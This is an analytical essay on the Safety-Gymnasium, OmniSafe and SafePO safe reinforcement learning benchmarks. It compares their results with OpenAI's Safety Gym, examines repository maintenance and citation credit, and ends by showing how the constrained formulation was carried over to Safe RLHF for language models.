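| TRPO-Lag | 0.51 | 0.40 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

SafePO has the better ratio in every comparison, but for both Lagrangian algorithms it stayed within the limit on fewer tasks than OpenAI's abandoned code did.

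On PointGoal1, for example, SafePO's PPO-Lag had a normalised reward of 0.47 and a normalised cost of 1.50, which is the 37.6 unsafe steps per episode calculated earlier. OpenAI's old code had a reward of 0.66 and a cost of 0.77, or about 19 unsafe steps per episode. The old code therefore had about 40% more reward and half the cost, and only the old code stayed within the limit.

A result from one task with a handful of seeds could be due to chance, especially as the comparison doesn't report the spread between runs, but the results on the other three navigation tasks were similar. On CarGoal1 and CarButton1, both versions of PPO-Lag stayed within the limit and OpenAI's earned more reward, though neither earned much on CarButton1. On PointButton1, SafePO's version earned slightly more but was 32% over the limit, while OpenAI's was just under it. Across the four navigation tasks, the ratio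 itself favours OpenAI's code, 0.47 to 0.31.

SafePO's lead therefore comes entirely from the velocity tasks, where its ratio for PPO-Lag is 1.02, against 0.38 for OpenAI's code. The gap in reward is widest for Humanoid, at 0.72 for SafePO and 0.07 for OpenAI's code. OpenAI wrote its code for navigation, and settings that suit a robot on wheels may well be wrong for a simulated human body. The appendix lists SafePO's settings in detail but not the ones the team used for OpenAI's code, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from better code and how much from better settings.

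The ratio of reward to cost is a doubtful score in any case, because the aim in a CMDP is to earn the most reward while keeping cost within a limit, and staying far below the limit doesn't count as better. On CarGoal1, OpenAI's PPO-Lag had a reward of 0.52 and a cost of 0.52, and SafePO's had a reward of 0.43 and a cost of 0.39. Both costs were within the limit, so OpenAI's was better because its reward was higher. But SafePO's has the higher ratio, 1.10 to 1.00, because its cost was lower. A robot that crept forward and earned almost nothing could have an enormous ratio if it hardly ever touched an obstacle.

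Averaging the costs before dividing also lets a low cost on one task hide a violation on another. SafePO's CPO has an average cost of 0.90, which looks safe, but CPO exceeded the limit on all four navigation tasks.

A ratio fixes the trade-off between reward and harm in advance, which OpenAI had adopted constrained RL to avoid. In the README, OpenAI recommended measuring the two separately, using the final reward, the amount by which the final policy exceeds the limit, and the rate of unsafe steps during training. The SafePO comparison omits unsafe steps during training, which matter a great deal for a robot that has to learn in the real world.

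The published scores imply that SafePO's PPO-Lag exceeded the limit by an average of 9% over the ten tasks (counting tasks within the limit as zero), compared with 4% for OpenAI's. For CPO, the averages were 21% for SafePO and 82% for OpenAI's code. The new CPO is therefore safer, with a lower cost on all ten tasks, although it also earned less reward on the four navigation tasks.

The weaker PPO-Lag results matter because researchers use PPO-Lag as a baseline that new algorithms have to beat. If SafePO's version really is worse at navigation than OpenAI's, some new algorithms tested against it will look like improvements when they only match the performance of OpenAI's 2019 version.

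## Repository records: who did the maintenance and how long it lasted

GitHub's records give a fair idea of who would have repaired SafePO's version of PPO-Lag if it needed repair. Developers save their work in commits, each a set of changes to the files. They usually propose changes in a pull request, which a maintainer can then merge into the main code. Users report faults and ask questions in issues, and the team occasionally publishes a numbered release. Each of these has a date and an account name.

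### Three people did most of the work

An Ecosyste.ms record from the first year of Ji and colleagues' Safety-Gymnasium repository shows 65 commits by nine accounts. One account, muchvo, made 37 of them. The team identifies muchvo as Borong Zhang in the OmniSafe README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces.

Ecosyste.ms measures how widely the work was shared by subtracting the leading account's share of the commits from 1:

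$$1-\frac{37}{65}\approx 0.43.$$

The score is 0 if one account made every commit and approaches 1 if many accounts made a few each. It is crude because it ignores how the other 28 commits were divided, so one colleague with 28 commits would give the same score as 28 colleagues with one each. It also counts accounts rather than people. The nine accounts here belong to six people, since two are bots (programs that propose routine updates) and Zhang used two e-mail addresses. With the bots removed and Zhang's commits combined, the score is 1 − 38/63, or about 0.40.

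The pull requests show a similar pattern. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / PKU-Alignment / safety-gymnasium issue stats* lists 68 by July 2024, of which Zhang had opened 38. The work on OmniSafe was more evenly shared. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / OmniSafeAI / omnisafe issue stats*, which dates from about mid-2023, lists 57 pull requests. The leading account had opened 16 of them, and other accounts had opened the remaining 72%.

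| Developer | Safety-Gymnasium commits, first year | Safety-Gymnasium pull requests, to July 2024 | OmniSafe pull requests, to about mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borong Zhang | 38 | 38 | 15 |
| Jiaming Ji | 9 | 12 | 14 |
| Jiayi Zhou | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| Xuehai Pan | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Weidong Huang | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Ruiyang Sun | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Others, including bots | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 65 | 68 | 57 |

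Zhang, Ji and Zhou, who share first authorship of both papers, opened about 80% of the pull requests in each project. They opened the same share across all of the team's repositories, 140 of the 176 pull requests in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / PKU-Alignment issue stats*. Ji is listed first on both papers but opened less than a third as many pull requests for Safety-Gymnasium as Zhang did.

Ji published the first five releases of Safety-Gymnasium, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of safety-gymnasium*. Zhang published the other seven, taking over within the first few months.

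Safety CLI, a service that checks Python packages for security problems, reproduces the notes for one OmniSafe release. They list what each person did, much of it housekeeping that readers of the papers would not notice. Zhou added algorithms and fixed ones that performed badly. Zhang uploaded a tutorial, repaired the plotting tool and fixed a dependency problem. Ji mostly handled documentation and reorganised parts of the code, Huang contributed a family of algorithms, and Pan simplified how the program stores its logs.

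### What the counts miss

By February 2025, OmniSafe had 189 commits and 187 merged pull requests, and Safety-Gymnasium had 70 commits and 65 merged pull requests. The numbers are so close that the team probably squashed each pull request into a single commit. If so, a commit can be anything from a spelling correction to months of work. Safety-Gymnasium's release notes list both a grammar fix in the README and the pull request that added the multi-agent tasks.

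People may also upload work that someone else did. For example, OmniSafe's pull request 209 added Sauté RL, the method in which the agent observes how much of its safety budget is left. Ji's account opened the request, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / PKU-Alignment/omnisafe issues and pull requests*, but the release notes credit Zhou. Four of the Safety-Gymnasium paper's ten authors (Yiran Geng, Yifan Zhong, Juntao Dai and Yaodong Yang) have no commits in the early record. They may have run experiments, supervised the others or written code that a colleague uploaded.

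These records don't measure hours worked. In 2023, a user asked how well CPO performed on the Point robot's Goal task. Answering that properly could take an afternoon of training runs and would not add to the commit count.

The statistics sites also give different figures. A later Ecosyste.ms snapshot, from about September 2025, lists only 32 pull requests for Safety-Gymnasium, compared with 68 the year before. Users cannot normally delete pull requests, and RepositoryStats counted 65 merged ones in February 2025, so the lower figure must be incomplete. The later snapshot's figures for individual accounts also add up to 37, not 32. The July 2024 figures are therefore the better guide to who did the work.

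### Were they students?

The sources only partly confirm who did the maintenance. The Safety-Gymnasium paper (Ji et al.) lists every author under Peking University's Institute for AI but does not give their positions. In the OmniSafe README, the team says Professor Yaodong Yang directs it, which would make the others his students, visitors or staff.

In May 2024, Pan's GitHub profile listed Pan as a PhD student at Peking University. Zhou was a visitor there during the Safety-Gymnasium work. Zhang's position matters most, because Zhang did more than anyone else on the environments, but there is no record of whether Zhang was an undergraduate, a doctoral student or a visitor at the time. There is also no record of which position Ji, Huang or Sun held.

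The three first authors gave private e-mail addresses in the paper, and Yang gave a university one. People who expect to leave their university have a reason to give a private address, but many permanent academics do so too. Students probably did most of the maintenance, as they do most of the programming in university groups, but the records confirm student work only by Pan, who made a seventh of the early commits.

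### After publication

The team published all 12 releases of Safety-Gymnasium within seven months of creating the repository. The last, version 1.2.0, came out on 22 August 2023, according to RepositoryStats' *PKU-Alignment / safety-gymnasium*. The paper appeared at NeurIPS a few months later, so the project has had no GitHub release since then.

The team may even have timed its work around the paper. In the notes for version 1.1.0, also from the summer of 2023, the team reports adding a full explanation of why three of its navigation tasks matter in practice. A reviewer might need that explanation more than someone who already uses the software.

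Commits to Safety-Gymnasium also fell, from 65 in its first year to only five between then and February 2025, the last around May 2024. Sources disagree on the date of OmniSafe's last stable release, version 0.5.0. RepositoryStats gives 27 May 2023, while Safety CLI gives 4 May 2024 and also lists an undated beta, version 0.5.1. Both dates are before JMLR published the OmniSafe paper in September 2024.

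| | Safety-Gymnasium | OmniSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Last stable release on GitHub | 22 August 2023 | May 2023 or May 2024 |
| Commits by February 2025 | 70 | 189 |
| Last commit before that count | About May 2024 | About October 2024 |
| Last push with a confirmed date | 27 February 2025 | 17 March 2025 |
| Issues in February 2025 | 4 open, 23 closed | 10 open, 99 closed |

SafePO's last push came earlier, on 20 March 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms. The same entry shows that its repository was created on 5 June 2022, five months before OmniSafe's, so the team was working on a shared library of algorithms earlier than the dates of the two main projects suggest.

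The date of a repository's last push or update may not reflect substantial work by a person. A GitHub listing dates a later update to Safety-Gymnasium to 4 December 2025 but doesn't show what changed, so the update may have been trivial. For safe-rlhf, the same team's language-model repository, Ecosyste.ms records a push on 24 November 2025 but no pull request merged in the past year, and three of that year's pull requests came from bots. A bot that proposes an update normally uploads it to the repository first, and GitHub counts the upload as a push even if no human looks at it.

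Users also waited longer for help. As of July 2024, Safety-Gymnasium issues had taken an average of about one month to close over the project's whole life, but two months in the most recent year. The average for pull requests was 11 days overall and 22 in the last year. These averages leave out anything still open, so they understate the delay if some issues never close.

Unresolved issues then seem to have accumulated. GitHub's count of open issues, which includes open pull requests, rose from 5 in February 2025 to 7 in May, as recorded by Ecosyste.ms, and to 10 by about September. The September snapshot lists nine new issues from the preceding year and no closing time for any of them, which suggests that all nine were still open. They had seven comments in total, so at least two had no reply. The average was 0.78 comments per issue, down from 2.83 a year earlier. This snapshot undercounts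 pull requests, so its issue figures may be off as well, but the rise in GitHub's count is consistent with them.

The project still had some supervision that year. In the same snapshot, two of the five pull requests had been merged, and those that closed did so in about 14 hours on average.

### The promise to reply within three days

The OmniSafe team tells users to post questions on GitHub and promises a reply "in 2-3 working days". That promise was still on OmniSafe's Python Package Index page in November 2025, eight months after the last push to the repository.

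It is hard to check whether the team kept its promise about reply times, because the statistics sites record when an issue closed, not when someone first replied. OmniSafe issues took an average of 27 days to close in mid-2023, which is compatible with the promise because a maintainer can reply the next day and then spend a month on the fix.

The early record is good. Ecosyste.ms lists 44 issues from roughly the first eight months of the project, 29 of them from people outside the team. All 29 are closed, and each has at least one comment. Some have many more. One issue, from a user who had tried three ways to run the code on Windows without success, has eight comments, although the team did not officially support Windows. The comment counts are consistent with the team's promise but do not prove that the team kept it, because they do not show who wrote the comments or how quickly.

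The team opened the other 15 issues. Several were effectively to-do items, such as a request for better test coverage. Others were questions, including one in which Zhou asked which cameras were available and what their names were. Ecosyste.ms also lists an early issue in which Zhou reported trouble with the standard command for installing from source. The developers may have been asking each other, or posting common questions so that users could find the answers. The 27-day average includes these issues, so it does not measure only how long outsiders waited.

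There is much less evidence for later years. OmniSafe had 10 open issues in February 2025, under a tenth of its total, which is respectable for research code. But someone has to be available to keep a promise of replies within days, and by mid-2026 the project had gone more than a year without a push.

### Old problems in new software

Safety Gym depended on old versions of other software, which was part of the reason the Peking University team replaced it. Their own project later had the same problem, though less severely.

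Pinning a dependency to an exact version protects a program from later changes in that dependency, but the user's other software may eventually need a newer version, and the old one may not work with newer releases of Python. An early list of Safety-Gymnasium's dependencies pins all six, including MuJoCo at 2.3.0 and pygame, which handles windows and keyboard input, at 2.1.0. The list predates version 0.3.0, when the team updated the Gymnasium pin to a newer release, so the other pins may have changed too. But Ji and colleagues warn in the README's note on versions 1.1.0 and 1.2.0 that Python 3.11 "is not supported for now" because of pygame.

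Python 3.11 came out in October 2022, three months before the team created the Safety-Gymnasium repository. The obstacle to supporting it may be just an old pin to pygame 2.1.0, which dates from 2021. Later versions of pygame run on Python 3.11, so a maintainer could loosen the pin in one line and then test the change. MuJoCo moved to version 3 in October 2023, two months after Safety-Gymnasium's last release.

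OmniSafe's history shows how quickly an attentive maintainer can fix dependency problems. In 2023 a user opened issue 196 about conflicting dependency versions. The next item, number 197, is a pull request from Zhang that removes the version pin on the joblib package. A little earlier, Zhang had opened another pull request that added a pin on PyTorch. Maintainers add and remove pins like this all the time, and when they stop, the pins stay as they were.

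In August 2026, the instructions on OmniSafe's *Installation* page still used Python 3.8, which has received no security fixes since Python's developers stopped supporting it in October 2024. The OmniSafe team lists 3.8, 3.9 and 3.10 as the versions it tests on Linux. Support for 3.10, the newest of these, was scheduled to end in October 2026.

A November 2024 list of the versions of Ji and colleagues' package on the package index is missing only 1.1.0. It includes 1.2.0 and also 1.2.1, which is dated 24 August 2023 and has no matching release on GitHub. The team may have first left 1.1.0 and 1.2.0 off the index because of their size, as the repository is about 490 MB and the index normally limits a file to 100 MB. They may then have found a way to shrink the package two days after the GitHub release and never updated the README.

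Few users get the newer versions. Over three months in 2026, version 1.0.0 made up 43% of downloads of the package by Ji and colleagues, and version 0.4.1 made up another 25%. Neither 1.2.0 nor 1.2.1 was among the eight most downloaded versions. This is odd, because the ordinary install command fetches the newest version that suits the user's machine. The team may have marked the 1.2 versions as withdrawn, which would make the command skip them unless the user asks for them by number. Other projects may also pin the older versions. The README's advice to download the latest environments by hand still seems to apply. Ji and colleagues wrote there that they planned to host the large files separately and told users to "stay tuned", but there has been no release since.

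These faults are less serious than Safety Gym's reliance on mujoco-py, because DeepMind still develops the MuJoCo bindings that Safety-Gymnasium uses. A competent user can work around a pinned dependency in about an hour, but Ji and colleagues meant to spare users this kind of version conflict.

### What the developers do now

The team moved to language models and has more recently returned to robots. In May 2024, the profile of Pan, a doctoral student, already described work on language models and alignment, and it displayed safe-rlhf alongside OmniSafe. As of July 2026, PKU-Alignment had 25 public repositories and still presented itself as a language-model team.

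However, the repositories with recent activity are not mainly about text. In March 2026, VLA-Arena was at the top of PKU-Alignment's list, last updated on 15 January 2026, followed by SafeVLA. The team describes VLA-Arena as an open-source benchmark for vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. The team is still building benchmarks and working on robots, but it is putting its effort into a new benchmark for a newer kind of model rather than into its old ones.

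Zhang and Zhou's current work is harder to establish. Zhang had most of the team's knowledge of the environments, so if Zhang has left or has no time, another member would have to learn how the code works before maintaining it.

### A second abandonment, or finished software?

Safety-Gymnasium is arguably finished. A benchmark's tasks should stay the same so that researchers can compare a score from 2023 with one from 2026. For this reason, the team put a version number in the name of every environment, and when it revised the velocity tasks in version 0.2.0, it renamed them from v0 to v1. On this view, three years without a new task are a good thing. The team also merged a few changes after the last release, has not labelled Safety-Gymnasium or OmniSafe an archive, and had closed about nine in ten of OmniSafe's issues by early 2025.

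But the team could update the installation while keeping the tasks fixed. A maintainer of finished software would still publish an occasional small release to allow a newer version of Python, and would correct the README. As far as the release records show, the team has done neither on the package index or on GitHub since August 2023, and open issues have accumulated. Maintenance in the narrow sense of keeping the software working as its dependencies change has lapsed, as it did with Safety Gym.

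OpenTrain's page on *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a paper that used OmniSafe, rates OmniSafe "stale" and warns of possible version conflicts because it had gone 460 days without a push. The same page recommends OmniSafe as the best-maintained code for reproducing the paper, though the only alternative it lists had gone even longer without a push. OpenTrain labels any project "stale" after a year without a push, whether or not the project needs one.

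The evidence fits "dormant" better than "finished" or "abandoned". The tasks are stable and people still install them, but nobody appears to be maintaining the packaging regularly. OpenAI labeled Safety Gym's README to warn users not to expect updates, whereas OmniSafe has no such warning and includes a promise to reply by the end of the week.

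## Publication and citation records: credit for the team and influence on later research

Universities reward papers but seldom reward answering GitHub issues, and the Peking University team published two papers about its software. Safety-Gymnasium appeared at NeurIPS and OmniSafe in the journal JMLR. Both venues had created a route for this kind of work, and the students would have received much less credit without it.

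### How software became a paper

NeurIPS opened its datasets and benchmarks track in 2021. Before that, researchers with a new set of simulated tasks had to compete with papers about new algorithms. OpenAI needed a venue less, because its name was enough to bring readers to the Safety Gym paper, which Ray and colleagues put on the company's website. Students early in their careers can't rely on name recognition to attract readers.

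Repairs alone would probably not have been enough to get the Safety-Gymnasium paper into NeurIPS. A version of Safety Gym with the same features that installed properly would have suited many users but been very hard to publish. In the paper's introduction, Ji and colleagues list three contributions: the environments, the algorithm library, and an analysis of 16 algorithms in 54 environments. They describe the bugs they fixed in Safety Gym in an appendix. The need for new contributions may help explain why the replacement for a suite of 27 tasks grew to include robot hands and a racetrack.

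The OmniSafe paper comes closer to crediting the software itself. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists it under "Machine Learning Open Source Software". The paper has four pages of text and two of acknowledgements and references, with no table of results. The May 2023 preprint had one in its appendix, where Ji and colleagues compared OmniSafe's ordinary RL algorithms with those of two established libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3. The results were mixed. On the Ant velocity task, OmniSafe's PPO earned a reward of about 4,296, against 2,607 for Tianshou and 1,781 for Stable-Baselines3. On HalfCheetah it earned 3,507, against 6,299 and 5,075. The team cut the appendix from the journal version. The editor who handled the paper, Joaquin Vanschoren, had also helped found the NeurIPS track.

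However, researchers get credit for publishing a paper only once. Ji and colleagues submitted the OmniSafe paper in May 2023 and revised it in September 2024, the month it came out. Commits to the repository continued until about October 2024 and then almost stopped. Safety-Gymnasium had its last GitHub release a few months before NeurIPS. Two cases are weak evidence, and the team was moving to language models over the same period, but the timing is what one would expect if people maintain research software mainly while they have a paper under review.

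### Author order and later contributors

The Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe papers each have ten authors, nine of whom are on both. Ji is the first author on both papers, and Yaodong Yang, the corresponding author, is last. The second author is Zhang on the Safety-Gymnasium paper and Zhou on the OmniSafe paper. Both papers list Ji, Zhang and Zhou as equal contributors in a footnote, and the OmniSafe paper's footnote also lists them as "core developers".

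The change in second author matches the repository records. Zhang opened far more pull requests than Zhou for Safety-Gymnasium, while Zhou opened slightly more for OmniSafe. Ji's place as first author does not follow from those counts, though Ji may have done more of the planning or writing. The equal-contribution note is meant to correct for the author order, but it appears only on the first page of the paper. Other researchers cite "Ji et al.", which leaves out Zhang, who did most of the work on the environments.

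The papers came at a useful time for Ji. On *Jiaming Ji*, a personal web page with news up to February 2024, Ji mentions being a first-year doctoral student under Yang. Ji must therefore have started on the software before the doctorate, when a first-author paper is very valuable.

The PDF of Safety-Gymnasium, by Ji and colleagues, lists Juntao Dai as an author, but the NeurIPS programme entry and the reference that the team asks users to copy both list Josef Dai. These are almost certainly the same person, but a citation index could easily split the citations between two people.

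Fixing bugs after publication brings almost no credit. Ji and colleagues ask users of Safety-Gymnasium in the README to cite the NeurIPS paper, and each citation credits the same ten authors, no matter who wrote the code the user relies on. By about September 2025, four accounts not on the team's published member list had each opened two pull requests. Unless these accounts belong to some of the ten authors, their owners gain nothing from citations. An author who fixes a bug now gains little more, because the paper is already on their CV. The fix may keep a few users who would otherwise have left, and some of them may cite the paper.

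### Why citation totals mislead

Citation totals are the usual measure of academic credit, but they are hard to trust for these papers. The 2026 Rankless profile *Jiaming Ji*, based on data from the open index OpenAlex, lists 15 papers. One is about zinc alloys and another about lung transplants, so the profile evidently combines several people with the same name. Neither Safety-Gymnasium nor OmniSafe appears among the titles, although one entry has no title. The only useful figure is for APPO, the team members' 2023 algorithm, which has seven indexed citations. Rankless indexes a citation only if the citing paper has itself been cited, so this figure is on the low side.

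In their reference lists, Ji and colleagues give the 2019 Safety Gym paper the preprint number of a different paper, on batch reinforcement learning. That number dates from October 2019, the month before OpenAI released the Safety Gym paper. An index that matches references by number could give OpenAI's citations to the wrong people. Safety-Gymnasium appears in some reference lists with the year 2023 and in others with 2024. Anyone who wanted to compare the three papers fairly would have to merge such variants by hand.

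Anyone counting citations would also have to separate the reasons for citing. Ray and colleagues' paper is the usual reference for both the Safety Gym tasks and PPO-Lag, so a paper can cite it without using Safety Gym. Ji and colleagues reinforce this habit in their table of OmniSafe's algorithms, where they credit Ray and colleagues with the Lagrangian versions of five algorithms. A researcher who copies the credits from that table will cite OpenAI even if they have never run its code.

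### Do users of the successor still cite the original?

Some later papers credit both OpenAI and the university team, and describe the relationship between their benchmarks correctly. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites both benchmarks and calls Safety-Gymnasium "a modern successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym". *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) also cites both and describes Safety-Gymnasium as an upgrade. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) cites the OmniSafe paper and the 2019 Safety Gym paper. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a new safe RL algorithm, credits Ji and colleagues for the tasks and Ray and colleagues for PPO-Lag.

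In other papers, the credit is unclear or wrong. The appendix of *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes "Safety Gymnasium", the successor, to Ray and colleagues, who created the original Safety Gym. In *SHAPO* (2026), the researchers say they used Safety Gym and cite only OpenAI's paper for it. They call their tasks PointGoal1-v0 and PointButton1-v0. OpenAI put "Safexp-" in front of these names and the Peking University team puts "Safety", so a reader can't tell which program they ran. If it was the newer one, the team that made it usable got no credit in this paper.

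The team also gets credit for things it did not invent. *CAPSULE* (2026) describes the velocity tasks as a benchmark "introduced in Safety Gymnasium", but Ji and colleagues themselves credit these tasks to a 2020 paper by Yiming Zhang, Quan Vuong and Keith Ross. The team added an official version that people could install, which led some readers to credit it with inventing the tasks.

### Which tasks become standard

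A benchmark's maintainers can influence later research in three ways: their tasks may become standard, other researchers may copy their cost limit and metrics, and their library's algorithms may become the usual baselines. The papers discussed here include examples of each. All of these papers use or discuss the software, so they cannot show what share of the field does.

The navigation and velocity tasks have become popular. *CSPO* uses five tasks in which a simulated body has to run and four in which a robot has to navigate. *SGPC* (2026), which also introduces a new algorithm, uses eight tasks of the same two kinds. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) uses all six single-agent velocity tasks and four navigation tasks, the same split Ji and colleagues used to compare SafePO with older code.

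None of these three papers describes using the vision tasks or the robot hands. The successful parts of Safety-Gymnasium are therefore mostly those the team inherited from OpenAI or from common practice. This is good evidence that the team kept the older tasks in use, but weaker evidence that it changed what researchers study.

OpenAI's design may not need the Peking University code either. For *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026), the researchers rebuilt the Goal task for the Point and Car robots in MJX, a version of MuJoCo that runs on graphics processors and similar chips. Point has 12 motion-sensor readings and three rings of 16 lidar readings, one each for the goal, the hazards and the vase. That makes

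$$12+3\times16=60$$

observations, in the arrangement that OpenAI devised in 2019. They cite both earlier suites as models. *CRAX* (2026), which presents a benchmark built for speed, also has the Safety-Gymnasium paper in its references. Both projects suggest that some researchers now want faster simulation than Safety-Gymnasium offers. Its maintainers could have responded to this demand, but they have published no release since 2023.

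Not everyone accepts these tasks as the standard. The reviewers who called Safety-Gymnasium an upgrade recommended a different suite, Safe-Control-Gym, as the most suitable benchmark. It simulates small flying drones and a pole balanced on a cart. Their review covers methods that use mathematical certificates of safety, so they may want something different from a benchmark than most people in safe RL do.

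### Who copies the cost limit and the metrics

The limit of 25 came from OpenAI, whose algorithm code already used it as the default. Many researchers still use it, but by no means all:

| Paper | Tasks | Cost limit per episode |
|---|---|---|
| *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* | Ten from Safety-Gymnasium | 25, with exceptions for some baselines |
| *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* | Rebuilt Goal tasks | 25 |
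| *SGPC* | Eight from Safety-Gymnasium | 25, then 15 and 5 |
| *SHAPO* | Two that it credits to Safety Gym | 10 |

*SB-TRPO* (2025) went further and set the limit to 0, with the aim of training policies that almost never do anything unsafe. This is a problem for Lagrangian algorithms. Costs are never negative, so the total can't drop below 0, and the penalty can rise but never fall. A Lagrangian agent may therefore learn to do very little.

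A single limit for every task can also leave every method with little reward on some tasks, which makes those tasks a poor test of whether an agent can be safe and useful at once. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) normally uses a limit suited to each task, but it also reports a check with the limit set to 20 on all of them. In that check, PPO-Lag earned a reward of 23.50 on Goal but only 1.81 on Push and 2.62 on Button, and the other three methods also earned little on Push and Button. The paper concludes that the limit made the methods impossible to tell apart. That is a bit too strong, since costs on Push ranged from 14.42 to 28.21, which is a real difference in safety.

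The team's own results for Button, with a limit of 25, support the same conclusion. The Safety-Gymnasium paper has scores for five Button tasks, one per robot. Among the algorithms that stayed within the limit, the best reward was 10% of ordinary PPO's for Ant, 2% for Doggo, 1% for Car and about zero for Point. For Racecar, no safe RL algorithm stayed within the limit. Push was much less of a problem in these results. The team could have proposed a different limit for Button, and its proposal would have had some influence because it maintained the suite. It kept 25, which made scores easier to compare with older ones but left the Button tasks close to useless for ranking algorithms.

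OpenAI's influence on metrics is easier to find than the team's. *SHAPO* reports the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the number of steps, and cites Ray and colleagues for the definition. *SB-TRPO* calls average reward and average cost "the standard metrics" and adds a measure of how probable a completely safe episode is. Neither paper describes using the ratio of reward to cost with which Ji and colleagues ranked SafePO, and that ratio can be misleading.

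### Algorithms supplied as baselines

The team probably has its greatest influence through the algorithms in its libraries. A researcher with a new algorithm has to show that it beats several older ones, and writing those from scratch takes weeks. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a page of the documentation, offers default settings for each algorithm, scripts that reproduce the team's results, and the raw data. (On-policy algorithms learn only from the current policy's own recent experience.)

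*CSPO* is the clearest case. The researchers compared their algorithm with 11 others and implemented all 12 in OmniSafe. The OmniSafe README lists eight of the 11 as supplied algorithms, so the researchers presumably had to add the other three, including APPO, themselves.

The evidence from *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which robot hands play the piano, is less direct. *OmniPiano* supports 14 safe RL algorithms, all of which are in OmniSafe's table. One is listed as OnCRPO, which is OmniSafe's name for an algorithm its inventors called CRPO. The *OmniPiano* researchers may have written their own code, but they very probably took at least the list from OmniSafe. They set their own cost limits, which range from 11.26 to 19.95 and equal 2% or 5% of the number of steps in the piece of music.

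Default settings spread in the same way. *SB-TRPO* used SafePO's defaults wherever an existing setting applied. This saves effort and protects researchers from the suspicion of deliberately tuning the competing algorithms badly. But a poor default makes every new algorithm compared against it look better than it is, and SafePO's version of PPO-Lag already did worse on navigation than OpenAI's old code. Few people would notice, because the papers would appear to confirm one another.

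Some researchers write their own baselines. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* uses Safety-Gymnasium for its tasks but implements all but two of the methods in a single codebase of its own, so that differences in scores would come from the algorithms and not the surrounding code. A benchmark team can therefore set the standard for environments without supplying the algorithms.

### The team's own algorithms in its library

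A team that decides which algorithms users can run with one command has an obvious conflict of interest if some of them are its own. In the copy of the OmniSafe README held by Ecosyste.ms, seven papers appear under the heading "Latest SafeRL Papers". Team members co-wrote two of them, on CUP and APPO. Long Yang and Linrui Zhang, who worked on CUP, also co-wrote a third, on an algorithm called P3O. The list includes no note of these connections.

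An innocent explanation is that all seven papers date from 2022 or 2023, and the team could easily get correct code for CUP and APPO from the people who wrote them. The team also did little to promote APPO, which is in the list of papers but not in the table of algorithms users can run.

The published results make the conflict look less serious still. The Safety-Gymnasium paper includes scores for eight safe RL algorithms on 26 single-agent tasks. An algorithm does best on a task if it earns the highest reward among those that stay within the cost limit. On that basis, the scores come out as follows:

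| Algorithm | Best outright | Joint best |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lag | 5 | 0 |
| CPPO-PID | 5 | 1 |
| PPO-Lag | 4 | 0 |
| RCPO | 4 | 0 |
| CPO | 3 | 1 |
| CUP | 2 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 0 | 1 |
| PCPO | 0 | 0 |

CUP, the team's own algorithm, ranks sixth of eight in outright wins. In one of its two wins, the Button task for Doggo, it earned only 2% of ordinary PPO's reward. A team that wanted to rig the comparison would have chosen different settings or tasks. Many of the differences in the table are small and could be due to chance, so the table does not reliably rank the algorithms, but it does show that the team published results in which CUP did not stand out.

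The team can still benefit, because an algorithm can collect citations as a baseline even if it doesn't perform best. CUP is one of the baselines in *CSPO*, and in *OmniPiano* it is one of just five algorithms in the main safety experiments. The CUP paper was public before the library came out, so some researchers would have used the algorithm anyway. But because OmniSafe implements CUP, including it in a comparison takes less work than including an equally good algorithm that the library lacks. FOCOPS, P3O and the other outside algorithms that the team chose to implement have the same advantage.

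### From robots to language models

The idea of a separate cost has had its most visible success outside robotics. Later in 2023, Josef Dai, Xuehai Pan and colleagues published *Safe RLHF*, which applies a constraint to the training of language models. It appeared at ICLR 2024, another leading machine-learning conference, as a spotlight, a distinction given to a small share of accepted papers.

In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model then trains to produce answers with a high predicted reward. A single score has to cover everything people care about. If somebody asks how to make a poison, a refusal is harmless but unhelpful, and clear instructions are helpful but harmful, so annotators have to decide case by case which matters more.

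Dai and colleagues asked annotators to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and trained a model on each set of judgments. With $R$ for the reward model, $C$ for the cost model, $x$ for the user's prompt and $y$ for the answer, the language model $\pi$ has to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]+d\le 0,$$

where $d$ is a number that the designer can raise to make the constraint stricter. This is the CMDP of safe RL with a conversation in place of a robot, and training uses the same adjustable fine as PPO-Lag.

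The cost model needs something that the reward model does not. A model that learns only from comparisons predicts that answer $a$ is more harmful than answer $b$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(C(x,a)-C(x,b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Adding 10 to every cost leaves all these predictions the same, so a cost of zero has no particular meaning, and a limit at zero would be arbitrary. The annotators therefore also labelled each answer as harmful or harmless. Training pushes the cost of harmful answers above zero and the cost of harmless ones below it.

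The ACL Anthology page *Jiaming Ji* includes the abstract of a 2025 paper on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, in which Ji and colleagues again describe separate annotations for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The constrained formulation in Safe RLHF seems to have reached language models mainly through people who already did research on constrained algorithms, so the paper does not look like a reward for maintaining a benchmark. Six of its eight authors also worked on Safety-Gymnasium or OmniSafe, but the list leaves out two core developers, Zhang and Zhou, who together did most of the work on the software. The first author, Dai, has no commits in the early Safety-Gymnasium record but had helped to invent both CUP and APPO.

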